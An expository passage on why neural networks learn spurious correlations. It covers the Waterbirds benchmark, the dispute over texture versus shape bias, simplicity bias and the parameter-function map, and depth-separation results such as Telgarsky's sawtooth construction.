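# Why neural networks learn spurious correlations: depth, compositional structure and inductive bias

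## Spurious correlations, shortcuts and distribution shift

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link between a property of the input and the right answer that holds in the training data but weakens or disappears in other data. Neural networks, the models behind most current image and language systems, often rely on such links, so they score well on data like the training data and fail elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020), a survey that groups many such failures under the name "shortcut learning", describes a network that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays from several hospitals but did badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and could then guess the diagnosis reasonably well from that hospital's pneumonia rate.

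Researchers often study the problem on small tasks where they control the strength of the spurious correlation. One widely used task is Waterbirds, where a model classifies pictures of birds as waterbirds or landbirds.

### The Waterbirds task

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the task from two existing photo collections. They cut out each bird and pasted it onto a water background (ocean or lake) or a land background (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, puffins and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. In the test images, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, because there would otherwise be too few images of the rare combinations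 to measure performance on them.

Bird type and background together give four groups of images. The two groups in which bird and background match form the majority, and the other two form the minority. *Mind the GAP* (2024), a later paper on robustness to changes in the mix of groups, lists the number of images in each group. These counts can be used to calculate the score of a rule based only on the background, which labels an image "waterbird" whenever the background is water.

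| Group | Training images | Test images | Accuracy of the background-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | 100% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 | 0% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 | 0% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 | 100% |

The background-only rule is right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95.0%) but on exactly half of the test images. Average accuracy can hide this kind of failure, so researchers also report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, which is zero for this rule.

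A real network lands somewhere in between. Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, until it classified every training image correctly. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. (The average weights each group by its share of the training images, so it estimates performance on new pictures with the old mix of backgrounds.)

### How a network learns from such images

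A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as the numbers that encode an image's pixels, into a score. It consists of *layers*, each of which takes a list of numbers and produces a new list. A separate *unit* computes each number in the new list. A common type, the *ReLU unit* (for rectified linear unit), multiplies each incoming number in the list x by a weight from a list w, adds up the products and a constant b, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, which is written max(0, w·x + b). Without the cut-off at zero, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

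The weights and constants are the network's *parameters*. A layer of m such units, each with d inputs, has m(d + 1) parameters. *Depth* is the number of successive layers, and *width* is the number of units in a layer. ResNet-50 is *over-parameterized* because it has more than twenty million parameters, far more than Waterbirds has images, and can fit every training example.

Training sets the parameters. Write the label y as +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let the network answer with the sign of its score f(x). The product y·f(x) is then positive when the answer is right, and it measures the *margin*: how far the example lies on the correct side of the boundary between the two answers. A *loss* turns the margin into a penalty. The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y·f(x))), is large for a confident mistake and close to zero for a confident right answer. *Gradient descent* lowers the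 average loss over the training images in many small steps. At each step it computes how the loss would change with each parameter, and moves every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the loss:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ),

where θ stands for all the parameters, L for the average loss and η for the step size. Nothing in L refers to birds or backgrounds. Any property of the pixels that lowers the average will do, and the 56 waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of that average.

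Training examples come from the *training distribution*, which determines how often each combination of bird and background occurs. The examples used to evaluate the model come from the *test distribution*. When the two differ, as they do in Waterbirds, there is a *distribution shift*.

### What counts as spurious

A *spurious feature* is a property of the input that predicts the label in training but whose relation to the label changes or vanishes in other data. A *core feature* is one whose relation to the label holds in every setting of interest. A *shortcut* is a model's decision rule that uses a spurious feature and succeeds on data like the training data. A spurious correlation can exist in the data without the model using it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field's terms and methods, also distinguishes correlations in the data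 from shortcuts in the model, and adds that the task determines which features are relevant. If the task were to classify habitats instead of birds, the background would be the core feature and the bird would be the spurious one.

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) gives a stricter definition. It splits the input into a core part and a remainder, and calls the remainder spurious if, given the core part, it still carries information about the target during training but none in use. In the paper's example, a model predicts which of two search algorithms will do better at finding the low points of a mathematical function, using numerical features of that function. Both algorithms use only the order of the function's values, so stretching the values without reordering them does not affect the search, but it does change many of the features.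 The model explained 85% of the variation in the outcome on the original functions and 23% on the stretched ones. A model restricted to features that stretching does not change explained 45% on both. The correct answers were the same for both sets of functions, so the drop shows that the first model relied on information that the algorithms ignore.

Under the strict definition, the background in Waterbirds would not count as spurious for a model that could identify every bird without error. The species determines the label, so the background would add no information, even in training. The definition applies only where the core part, as the model extracts it, leaves some doubt about the label. The looser definition avoids this problem.

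Shortcuts are easy to confuse with overfitting to noise. A model that overfits has learned accidents of its particular training examples, so it fails on new examples from the same distribution. A model that relies on a shortcut does well on those examples and fails only when the distribution shifts. The 2020 survey by Geirhos and colleagues illustrates this with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same layout but dropped to guessing when the positions varied freely, because it had learned location. Shape would have fitted the training images equally well, and so would the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network learned location because of its *inductive bias*, meaning whatever makes a learner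 prefer one function over others that fit the training data equally well. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position, could not have learned this shortcut.

In practice, the two failures can occur together. The ResNet-50 above correctly classified all its training images of waterbirds on land, so some of its errors on new ones reflect memorization. But Sagawa and colleagues also trained the network with a penalty on large parameters, strong enough to stop it from fitting every training image. Its test accuracy was then 95.7% on average but 21.3% on the worst group. Worst-group accuracy was only 35.7% even on the training images, where overfitting cannot explain the errors.

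Bell and Wang (2024) point out in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* that a spurious correlation in statistics is a non-causal one, which arises by chance or because a third variable, the confounder, drives both quantities. For example, the moon's phase drives both the tides and the brightness of the night, so brightness predicts the tide without causing it. This correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, yet it is stable and useful. Bell and Wang found that very few papers in their sample of the machine-learning literature relied on causal definitions. Researchers instead judged a correlation by whether it was relevant to the task, generalized to new data, matched what a human would use, or did harm. Robustness depends on whether a correlation stays stable under a distribution shift, and non-causal correlations can.

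Adversarial sensitivity is a third related problem. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) defines adversarial examples as small perturbations that make a model misclassify an input. Someone typically has to search for such a perturbation, whereas an image of a gull in front of a forest requires no search, and the change of background is easy to see. The two problems can overlap, because some perturbations may exploit patterns that carry information about the label but that people cannot detect.

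### When the spurious cue is the better guide

A learner can rely on a shortcut without making a mistake, as a small calculation shows. Suppose two labels are equally common and the input contains just two cues, each of which points to one of the labels. The core cue is right 90% of the time and the spurious cue 95% of the time, and their errors are independent given the label.

Only the spurious cue is right with probability 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095, and only the core cue is right with probability 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045. So when the cues disagree, the spurious cue is right 68% of the time (0.095/0.140). When they agree, following either one gives the same prediction. The most accurate rule for the training distribution therefore always follows the spurious cue and scores 95%, against 90% for a rule that follows the core cue.

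If the spurious cue becomes random, the first rule's accuracy falls to 50% while the second's stays at 90%. The learner made no error, because the first rule was the best one for the data it had, and a larger sample from the same distribution would not have changed that. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related result for regression. It shows a trade-off between the strength of the learned spurious correlation and the test loss, which implies that such correlations can improve performance on data like the training data.

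The example also supplies a yardstick. Code each cue as +1 or −1. The log-odds of the label, the quantity that a model trained on the logistic loss should approach, are then

2.20 × (core cue) + 2.94 × (spurious cue),

because ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 and ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. These weights are what the predictive value of each cue warrants. A model that gave the spurious cue a much larger share would be relying on it too much, even though its yes-or-no answers would be the same. The balance also shifts as more core information comes in. With a second, independent core cue that is also right 90% of the time, the two core cues together carry a weight of 4.39 and outvote the spurious one whenever they agree.

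### Texture and shape, a disputed case

Texture is harder to call spurious than a forest behind a bird, because an elephant's skin is part of the elephant. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) studied convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images with conflicting shapes and textures, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people classified by shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50 did so 22.1% of the time. The same architecture classified by shape 81% of the time after training on a version of ImageNet repainted in the styles of random paintings.

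That last result suggested that the data was a cause, and Hermann and colleagues followed it up. Standard training uses random crops of each photograph, which often cut through an object's outline. Training on centre crops instead raised ResNet-50's share of shape choices from 19.5% to 28.4%. Combining less severe random crops with blur, noise, colour distortion and longer training raised it to 62.2%.

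Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the original finding. They object that the transferred "texture" also carried colour and pieces of outline, and that it filled the background as well as the object, which strengthened its signal. They add that the human participants answered by clicking on silhouette-like icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. They instead remove one kind of information at a time from ordinary photographs and measure how much accuracy remains. They remove texture by smoothing the image, and shape by cutting it into a grid and shuffling the pieces, using a coarse grid for the overall outline and a fine one for local parts.

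| Share of original accuracy kept | Without texture | Without global shape | Without local shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% |

On these figures, the older network depends mainly on local shape, and better training removes much of that dependence. Comparisons across columns need some care because the two treatments were not equally strong. By the paper's measures, smoothing left about half of the texture, while fine shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that suppression is never complete and that shuffling adds artificial edges. Comparisons down a column are safer, and under fine shuffling they show a very large gap between people and the older network.

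The two experiments also measure different things, and both results could be true of the same network. Suppose texture t and shape s are each +1 or −1, both always match the label in ordinary photographs, and the network classifies by the sign of 2t + s. When the cues conflict, its answer always matches the texture. When the texture is smoothed away, t = 0 and the score is s, so the answer is still always right.

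Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that when networks could choose from the full set of labels, convolutional networks named the correct shape on only 4% of the 2018 images and the correct texture on 21%. The widely cited ratio of shape to texture answers therefore leaves out most of the networks' answers. They also argue that the 2025 study does not fully account for low-level texture. Their own test uses images that contain only one cue and records how high the network ranks the correct label. ResNet-50's texture preference is 0.49 on this test, close to neutral, compared with 0.77 on the older images. The test shows which cues a network can use in isolation, but not which cue it follows when both are present. The result probably also depends in part on the choice of classes, ten that people recognise by shape and ten by texture.

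The strong 2018 claim that texture dominates in networks trained on ImageNet now looks doubtful. Whether texture is a spurious feature depends on the settings in which the network is meant to work. In ordinary photographs, the texture of elephant skin predicts elephants both in training and in use, and it fails to do so only in sketches, silhouettes and repainted images. In aerial and satellite images, where Burgert and colleagues found the greatest dependence on texture, the surface pattern of a field may well be the core feature.

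### Reliance beyond predictive value

In Waterbirds, by contrast, the core feature is clearly the bird. Sagawa and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 to minimize the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss, again with a strong penalty on large parameters. Worst-group accuracy rose to 84.6%, so the network can extract far more about the bird than ordinary training led it to use. Average accuracy was 96.6%, slightly below the 97.3% of ordinary training, so some use of the background may have been worthwhile on the training distribution, as in the two-cue example. It is hard to say how much, because the task does not determine how reliably a network can tell the birds apart.

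Experiments that fix in advance each feature's *predictivity* (how often the feature alone gives the right label) can show whether a network relies on a spurious feature more than its predictivity warrants. Any excess must come from the learner, perhaps from how easily it can extract the feature (*availability*) or from a preference for simple functions (*simplicity bias*).

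## What counts as a simple function for a neural network

A preference for simple functions could explain why a network relies on a spurious feature more than the feature's predictivity warrants, but only if the rule based on that feature is simpler than the alternative. Researchers use several measures of simplicity, and which rule is simpler can depend on the measure.

### Measures of simplicity

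The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a function is the length of the shortest computer program that computes it. No algorithm can compute this length for every function, so researchers approximate it with data compression, usually with *Lempel-Ziv complexity*. This approximation is easiest to apply to a *Boolean function*, which turns a string of n bits into a single bit. Listing its outputs for all 2^n inputs describes the function completely. The Lempel-Ziv algorithm scans this list and adds each new pattern to a dictionary, so a repetitive list produces few entries and has low complexity.

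Other measures concern how the output varies across inputs. Fourier analysis breaks a function into waves, and the function counts as simple if low-frequency waves dominate. A similar analysis uses polynomials, and the function counts as simple if low-degree terms dominate. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and computes a linear function on each, so another measure is the number of regions. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) points out that these measures are not equivalent, and that typical ReLU networks use far fewer regions than they could.

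A function's *share of parameter space* is the probability that a network with randomly drawn parameters computes it. It depends on the network and how the parameters are drawn, as well as the function.

The parity function shows how much the measures can differ. It outputs 1 if the number of ones in the input is odd and 0 if it is even. To compare it with other functions of seven bits, we code every input and output bit as +1 or −1. Each function can then be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of products of its inputs, and the squares of the weights add up to 1. The last column of the table gives the average number of inputs per product, with each product weighted by the square of its coefficient in the sum.

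| Function of seven bits | Shortest description | Single-bit flips that change the output | Average order of its terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | Very short | 0% | 0 |
| Copy the last bit | Very short | 14% | 1 |
| Parity | Very short | 100% | 7 |
| Outputs chosen by coin toss | About 128 bits | 50% on average | 3.5 on average |

Parity has one of the shortest descriptions, yet in the last two columns it is more complex than a function chosen by coin toss.

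Results for random networks agree with the last two columns. *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, 2018) studies very wide ReLU networks with random weights that classify strings of n bits. It proves that the nearest string with a different classification is on average at least √(n/(2π ln n)) bit flips away, which is about five flips for n = 1,000. When bits are flipped at random, the number of flips needed to change the classification grows in proportion to n, and in simulations it was about n/3. For a classifier chosen uniformly from all possible ones, the nearest string with a different classification is on average one flip away, and random flipping takes two flips on average to change the classification.

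A rough calculation shows why. The network's score has variance Q over the random draw of weights. Flipping one bit changes the score by a random amount with variance at most about 4Q/n. If the changes are independent, their total variance after h flips is 4hQ/n, which reaches Q only after n/4 flips. Before that, the score is unlikely to have changed sign. Parity changes at every flip, so its probability is exponentially small in n despite its short description. De Palma and colleagues write that random networks produce simple functions but are not likely to produce every simple function.

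### Drawing weights at random

The *parameter-function map* assigns to each setting of a network's parameters the function that the network then computes. Many settings lead to the same function. For small networks, researchers can directly estimate the share of parameter space that produces a given function by drawing settings at random and counting how often that function appears. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) did this in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* for a network with seven input bits, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one output bit. The network has 2,001 parameters and can compute almost all of the 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) Boolean functions of seven bits.

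They drew up to 10^10 settings. Some functions came up again and again, although a sample of that size would almost certainly contain no repeats if all functions were equally likely. All the frequent functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. The probability of the r-th most common function closely followed 1/(88.7r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2^128. On this curve, the most common function has a probability of about 1.1%, and probabilities span an estimated 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolation, because 10^10 draws are too few to measure how rare the rarest functions are.

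Valle Pérez and colleagues explain the pattern with a bound from algorithmic information theory:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where P(f) is the probability of drawing the function f, K(f) is its approximate Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on f.

The bound rests on a compression argument. If a short program can describe the parameter-function map, then f can be specified by that program followed by a code word for f. An efficient code gives the most probable functions the shortest code words and needs about log₂(1/P(f)) bits for f. K(f) is the length of the shortest description of f, so it is at most log₂(1/P(f)) plus a constant. Rearranging gives the bound, where a and b allow for the approximation of K.

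So a complex function cannot be probable, though some simple functions, such as parity, are also improbable. The evidence for a strong bias comes from the sampling and not from this argument, since a network that produced all 2^128 functions equally often would also satisfy the bound. Valle Pérez and colleagues found a similar relation between complexity and probability in a four-layer convolutional network that labelled 1,000 photographs, though they measured complexity there by how often a small change to an image changes its label.

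They proposed that this bias is the main reason over-parameterized networks generalize. Real tasks tend to have structure, so a learner that favours simple functions will often pick one close to the true function. Consistent with this, the small network's errors on unseen inputs increased with the complexity of the function it had to learn.

### Weakening the bias

A network with a simplicity bias may generalize well for some other reason. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) tested the connection between the bias and generalization by changing the strength of the bias. They replaced the ReLU with tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and +1. In tanh networks, the bias towards simple functions weakens as the spread of the random initial weights grows, whereas in ReLU networks it barely changes.

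They trained ten-layer networks on 64 of the 128 possible seven-bit inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 1.8 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picks one uniformly at random does no better than chance on the remaining inputs. On simple targets, networks with a weight spread of 1 did far better than chance, and those with a weight spread of 8 did significantly worse than that. Both did poorly on very complex targets.

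The network with a spread of 8 did poorly despite a strong bias toward simple functions, because complex functions are far more numerous. It gave the simplest functions about 10^25 times the average probability, but the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If the probability of each function falls with its complexity K as 2^(−K) while the number of functions grows as 2^K, the two effects cancel, and a random draw is as likely to have complexity 100 as complexity 20. If the probability falls only as 2^(−0.8K), complexity 100 is about 65,000 times as likely as complexity 20, although each individual complex function remains improbable.

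At a spread of 1, the measured distribution over complexity was nearly flat, as expected from the cancellation. At a spread of 8, it was weighted heavily towards complex functions. The published version of this work, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025), describes the bias as one that "exactly counteracts" the growth in the number of functions.

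Their account combines this starting distribution, called the *prior*, with the training data. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits m random training examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. The probability that a trained network ends at complexity K should then be roughly proportional to

P(K) × (1 − ε_K)^m,

where P(K) is the prior probability of complexity K and ε_K is the error of the best functions at that complexity. This formula contains no training process, yet it reproduced the main trends in what the trained networks learned. That matters because the spread of the initial weights also affects how training proceeds, so the comparison between spreads of 1 and 8 does not isolate simplicity by itself. In larger networks trained on handwritten digits and photographs, a wider spread again went with more complex initial functions and worse generalization, but Mingard and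 colleagues could not calculate the likelihood for networks of that size.

None of these experiments involved a distribution shift, but the formula implies that if a shortcut and the core rule both fit every training example, more data of the same kind will not separate them, because ε is zero for both on the training distribution. The choice between them then depends only on the prior. With a prior proportional to 2^(−K), a rule whose description is ten bits shorter is about a thousand times more likely. On the seven-bit tasks, too, the function that the strongly biased network learned most often was typically simpler than the target.

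### When every cue is perfect

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) created this kind of tie with images of simple coloured shapes. They sorted the training images into three classes so that colour, shape, size and orientation each identified the class perfectly. In one class, for example, every object might be red, triangular, small and upright. They then tested the trained networks on images that mixed the cues, such as a red object with the shape and size of another class. A network that relies only on colour scores 100% on these images when they are labelled by colour and 33% when they are labelled by shape.

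The researchers trained a plain feed-forward network, a small convolutional network (ResNet20) and a vision transformer, ten times each from different initial weights. All three relied mainly on colour and scored near 100% when colour defined the answer. The feed-forward network and the transformer scored about 33% when any other cue defined it. ResNet20 also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers stopped colour from predicting the class, size became the dominant cue.

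On photographs of faces, where ethnicity, gender and age predicted the label equally well, the networks relied most on ethnicity and least on age. No single cue dominated. The three together did not explain the networks' perfect accuracy on images like the training data, so the networks probably also used an unlabelled cue.

Because the cues were equally predictive, Scimeca and colleagues attribute the preference for colour to differences in the cues' complexity. They estimated complexity by training narrower and wider versions of ResNet20 on one cue at a time. The smallest version that could memorize the labels had 1,200 parameters for colour, 4,600 for size and 17,600 for shape. For orientation, even 273,000 parameters were not enough. This ranking exactly matches ResNet20's order of preference, which would happen by chance one time in 24 with four cues.

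They also looked for signs that colour-based solutions take up more of parameter space. They randomly shifted the parameters of networks that each relied on one cue, then retrained them on the tied data. Networks that relied on colour returned to colour even after large shifts, while networks that relied on other cues drifted towards colour. They then traced a curve of near-zero training loss through parameter space from a colour-based solution to an orientation-based one. The networks along most of the curve relied on colour.

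These tests give only a rough idea of volume. One curve samples very little of a space with many thousands of dimensions. The result of shifting and retraining depends on the training process as well as on how common each kind of solution is. That test also ranked shape ahead of size, the reverse of ResNet20's preference.

### The argument from abundance

Scimeca and colleagues argue that simple functions fill more of parameter space, that training finds a function with probability roughly proportional to the space it fills, and that shortcuts are simple. If all three claims hold, networks should tend to learn shortcuts whenever the training data permit them, but each claim can be challenged.

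Simple functions fill more of parameter space only under some measures of simplicity and in some networks. Parity, for example, has low Kolmogorov complexity but fills little of the space. A function's volume also depends on the distribution used to draw the parameters. *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries* (2026) compares the problem to picking points in a disc by drawing a distance from the centre and an angle uniformly, which crowds the points near the centre. In one limit of its analysis, the function that outputs zero everywhere dominates, even though its loss may be much higher than other functions'. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that the choice of distribution made little difference for their ReLU network, but it made a large difference in the tanh experiments.

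Fairly good evidence links a function's volume in parameter space to how often training finds it. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained between 10,000 and a million networks for each experiment and counted how often each function appeared, treating networks as the same function if they gave the same labels on a test set. They then compared the counts with the probability of getting each function by sampling parameters at random and keeping only the networks that fit the training data. They estimated these probabilities with a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that random networks approach as they become very wide. The estimates closely matched the observed frequencies across several architectures, data sets and variants of gradient descent.

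The agreement is approximate, however. Mingard and colleagues found smaller differences that depended on the training settings. Valle Pérez and colleagues had earlier reported that weights after training varied about ten times less than their calculation assumed, and that using the measured value made their predictions of generalization much worse. They suggested that gradient descent might add its own bias. Although probabilities span hundreds of orders of magnitude, a factor of a hundred could still determine whether a network learns a shortcut or a core rule when both are fairly common. The order in which gradient descent learns features is one possible source of such a factor.

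The claim that shortcuts are simple is an empirical generalization, since nothing in the definition of a spurious feature makes it simple. Colour is simpler than shape by most measures, but it is far from obvious that a forest is simpler than a gull. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* defends the claim by arguing that problems such as object recognition have resisted solution for decades, so a trivial solution that appears to work probably relies on superficial features. The paper therefore trains a low-capacity network to detect when a data set contains a shortcut. Such a detector would miss a complex shortcut and could flag a core feature that happens to be easy to learn.

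Saying that networks learn simple functions is also circular if "simple" means "whatever networks learn", and some measures come close to this. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) notes that earlier studies measured simplicity bias partly by the difference in accuracy between spurious and invariant features, but a bias defined that way cannot explain the difference. Similarly, if simplicity were defined as share of parameter space, the claim that simple functions take up more of that space would be true by definition.

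Scimeca and colleagues' explanation is partly circular, because they trained ResNet20 to find out which cues were simple and then used the answer to explain what ResNet20 learns. It still has content, because they measured simplicity on a separate task, memorizing one cue at a time, and the resulting parameter counts predicted the choice among competing cues, including colour's dominance in two other architectures. But the counts cannot distinguish a cue that needs a long description from one that gradient descent has trouble learning. Either could explain the failure to memorize orientation with 273,000 parameters.

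Lempel-Ziv complexity, frequency and sensitivity to bit flips avoid the problem because they can be calculated from the function alone, without any training. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) therefore treats simplicity bias as the basic explanation and volume as a consequence. It argues that the claim "functions that generalize well occupy a large volume" is either tautological or ill-defined, since a training set alone does not determine which functions generalize. In the tied data, for instance, whether colour or shape is the better cue depends only on the choice of test images.

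### How architecture changes the bias

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) examined which parts of a network produce the bias. They drew random weights for many architectures with two inputs and calculated each network's output on a grid of points. They then measured the complexity of the resulting image by its frequencies, the order of its polynomial terms and how well it compressed. The three measures agreed closely in these networks.

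ReLU networks almost always produced simple images, regardless of depth or the size of the weights. When tanh, sine or Gaussian units replaced the ReLUs, complexity rose sharply as depth or weight size increased. Two common components, residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) and layer normalization (which rescales the numbers inside the network to a standard range), lowered complexity or kept it stable. Multiplying internal signals together raised complexity, and width had no effect on it. Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies. Gradient descent could train it, but it generalized too poorly to be useful in practice.

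These results cast doubt on Scimeca and colleagues' suggestion that the preference for colour depends only on the nature of the cues. The suggestion rested on three different architectures all favouring colour, but those networks shared several of the components that push towards simplicity. The feed-forward network used ReLUs throughout, and standard versions of ResNet20 and vision transformers use ReLUs or close variants together with residual connections. The experiment therefore does not show whether a network without these components would also favour colour.

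The bias can also be too strong for a task. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes earlier work showing that transformers favour simple functions so strongly that they fail to learn from certain constructed noisy data sets. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, looked for such mismatches on ordinary tasks. Instead of using the ReLU, with its cut-off at zero, they optimized the function that each unit applies to its weighted sum. An inner loop trained a network with a fixed unit function, and an outer loop adjusted that function to improve accuracy on held-out data. The function consisted of about 50 points joined by straight lines, so it could take almost any shape.

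For image classification, the procedure gained almost nothing over ReLUs. When it started from the ReLU, it arrived at a smooth variant that many modern networks already use. When the networks instead had to predict the class as a number, such as the value of a handwritten digit, the designed activation functions clearly improved accuracy, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions. On 16 tabular data sets, where a small change in one column can change the answer abruptly, standard ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, and the designed activation functions closed the gap.

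Complexity does not explain all of the improvement. On one set of images, networks with ReLUs and networks with designed activation functions differed in accuracy at the same measured complexity, so the procedure must have changed other aspects of the inductive bias too. Teney and colleagues report that, on data with shortcuts, different activation functions led networks to use different image features. A cue's place in the order of preference therefore depends partly on the network, and the number of parameters needed to use the cue may too.

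## How depth and composition change the parameters a function needs

The number of parameters needed to represent a function depends on how a network arranges its units. Some functions take a few dozen units in a deep network but thousands in a network with a single *hidden layer*, a layer between the input and the final score. A *depth separation* is a proof that some function needs far more units in a shallow network than in a deeper one. Such proofs concern the smallest network that can represent a function and don't establish whether training would find that network.

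### The sawtooth

The best-known example starts from the *tent map*, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as its input goes from 0 to 1:

m(x) = 2x for x up to 1/2, and m(x) = 2 − 2x from there to 1.

On this interval, two ReLU units are enough:

m(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − 1/2).

Below 1/2, only the first unit is active and the slope is 2. Above 1/2, the second unit adds −4 to the slope, making it −2.

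The tent map's output also lies between 0 and 1, so a second copy can take it as input. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as the property that makes repeated composition natural for a deep network. As x goes from 0 to 1/2, m(x) rises from 0 to 1, and the second copy traces a complete tent. As x goes from 1/2 to 1, m(x) falls back to 0, and the second copy traces another tent. So m(m(x)) has two teeth and four straight pieces. Each further copy doubles the number of pieces, so ten copies give 1,024 pieces with 20 hidden units, two in each of ten layers. Telgarsky (2015) used this construction in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* to separate deep from shallow networks.

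A network with one hidden layer needs far more units to represent the same function. A ReLU unit with a single input has one bend, at the point where its weighted sum crosses zero. A weighted sum of N such units bends in at most N places. A function with 1,024 pieces has 1,023 bends, so it needs at least 1,023 units.

The difference comes from a counting rule, which Telgarsky proves as a lemma. Adding a function with *a* pieces to one with *b* pieces, as extra width does, gives at most *a* + *b* pieces, while feeding one into the other, as extra depth does, can give as many as *a* × *b*.

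A network can get most of this saving without being very deep. Composing five tent maps gives a function with 32 pieces, which one hidden layer of 32 units can compute. Two such layers in sequence give all 1,024 pieces. The table compares several ways to build the same sawtooth.

| Hidden layers | Units in each | Hidden units in total | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 3,073 |
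| 2 | 32 | 64 | 1,153 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 93 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 61 |

The first row has one more unit than the bends require, because an extra unit has to set the initial slope. Adding a second hidden layer removes 960 of the 1,024 units, but going from five layers to ten removes none.

### When approximation is enough

Telgarsky used a classification task to show that a shallow network cannot even approximate the sawtooth with far fewer units. The task has 1,024 evenly spaced points between 0 and 1, with labels that alternate between 0 and 1. The deep network classifies every point correctly because the sawtooth is 0 at the even-numbered points and 1 at the odd-numbered ones.

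Suppose a function has t straight pieces, and we predict 1 where its value is at least 1/2 and 0 elsewhere. Each piece crosses 1/2 at most once, so the prediction is constant on each of at most 2t intervals. Intervals with only one or two points contain at most 4t points in total. In every other interval, the labels alternate but the prediction doesn't change, so at least a third of the points are misclassified. The fraction of the n points misclassified is therefore at least (n − 4t)/(3n). A network with one hidden layer of 100 units has at most 101 pieces, so it misclassifies at least 20% of the 1,024 points.

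Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, extended the result to networks of any depth. For every whole number k and any number of inputs, there is a function with two properties:

- A ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units in total computes it exactly.
- Every ReLU network with at most k layers and at most 2^k units differs from it by at least 1/64 on average over inputs between 0 and 1.

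For k = 20, a network with 16,008 layers and 24,012 units computes the function, and no network with 20 layers and a million units approximates it closely. For k = 10, the theorem shows no saving, because the deep network has 3,012 units and the bound rules out only shallower networks with up to 1,024. The theorem first shows a saving at k = 13. The survey *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the lower bound also covers certain convolutional networks and boosted decision trees.

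Telgarsky's theorem relies on one specially constructed hard function for each k, a sawtooth. It does not show that functions of practical interest resemble a sawtooth. The sawtooth is also steep, since composing ten tent maps gives slopes of ±1,024.

### One hidden layer against two

Depth can also help with much less steep functions. Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, proved a separation between networks that differ by a single layer. They work with d inputs and two fixed constants, c and C. For every d above C, they construct a function and a probability distribution over inputs such that:

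- A network with two hidden layers, whose width grows in proportion to d^(19/4), computes the function.
- Every network with one hidden layer of at most c·e^(cd) units has a mean squared error of at least c.

So a width that grows polynomially with d is enough for two hidden layers, while one hidden layer needs a width that grows exponentially.

The function depends, approximately, only on the input's distance from the origin. A network with two hidden layers can approximate it easily. The first layer approximates the square of each coordinate, and the sum of these squares is the squared distance. The second layer applies a one-variable function to that sum.

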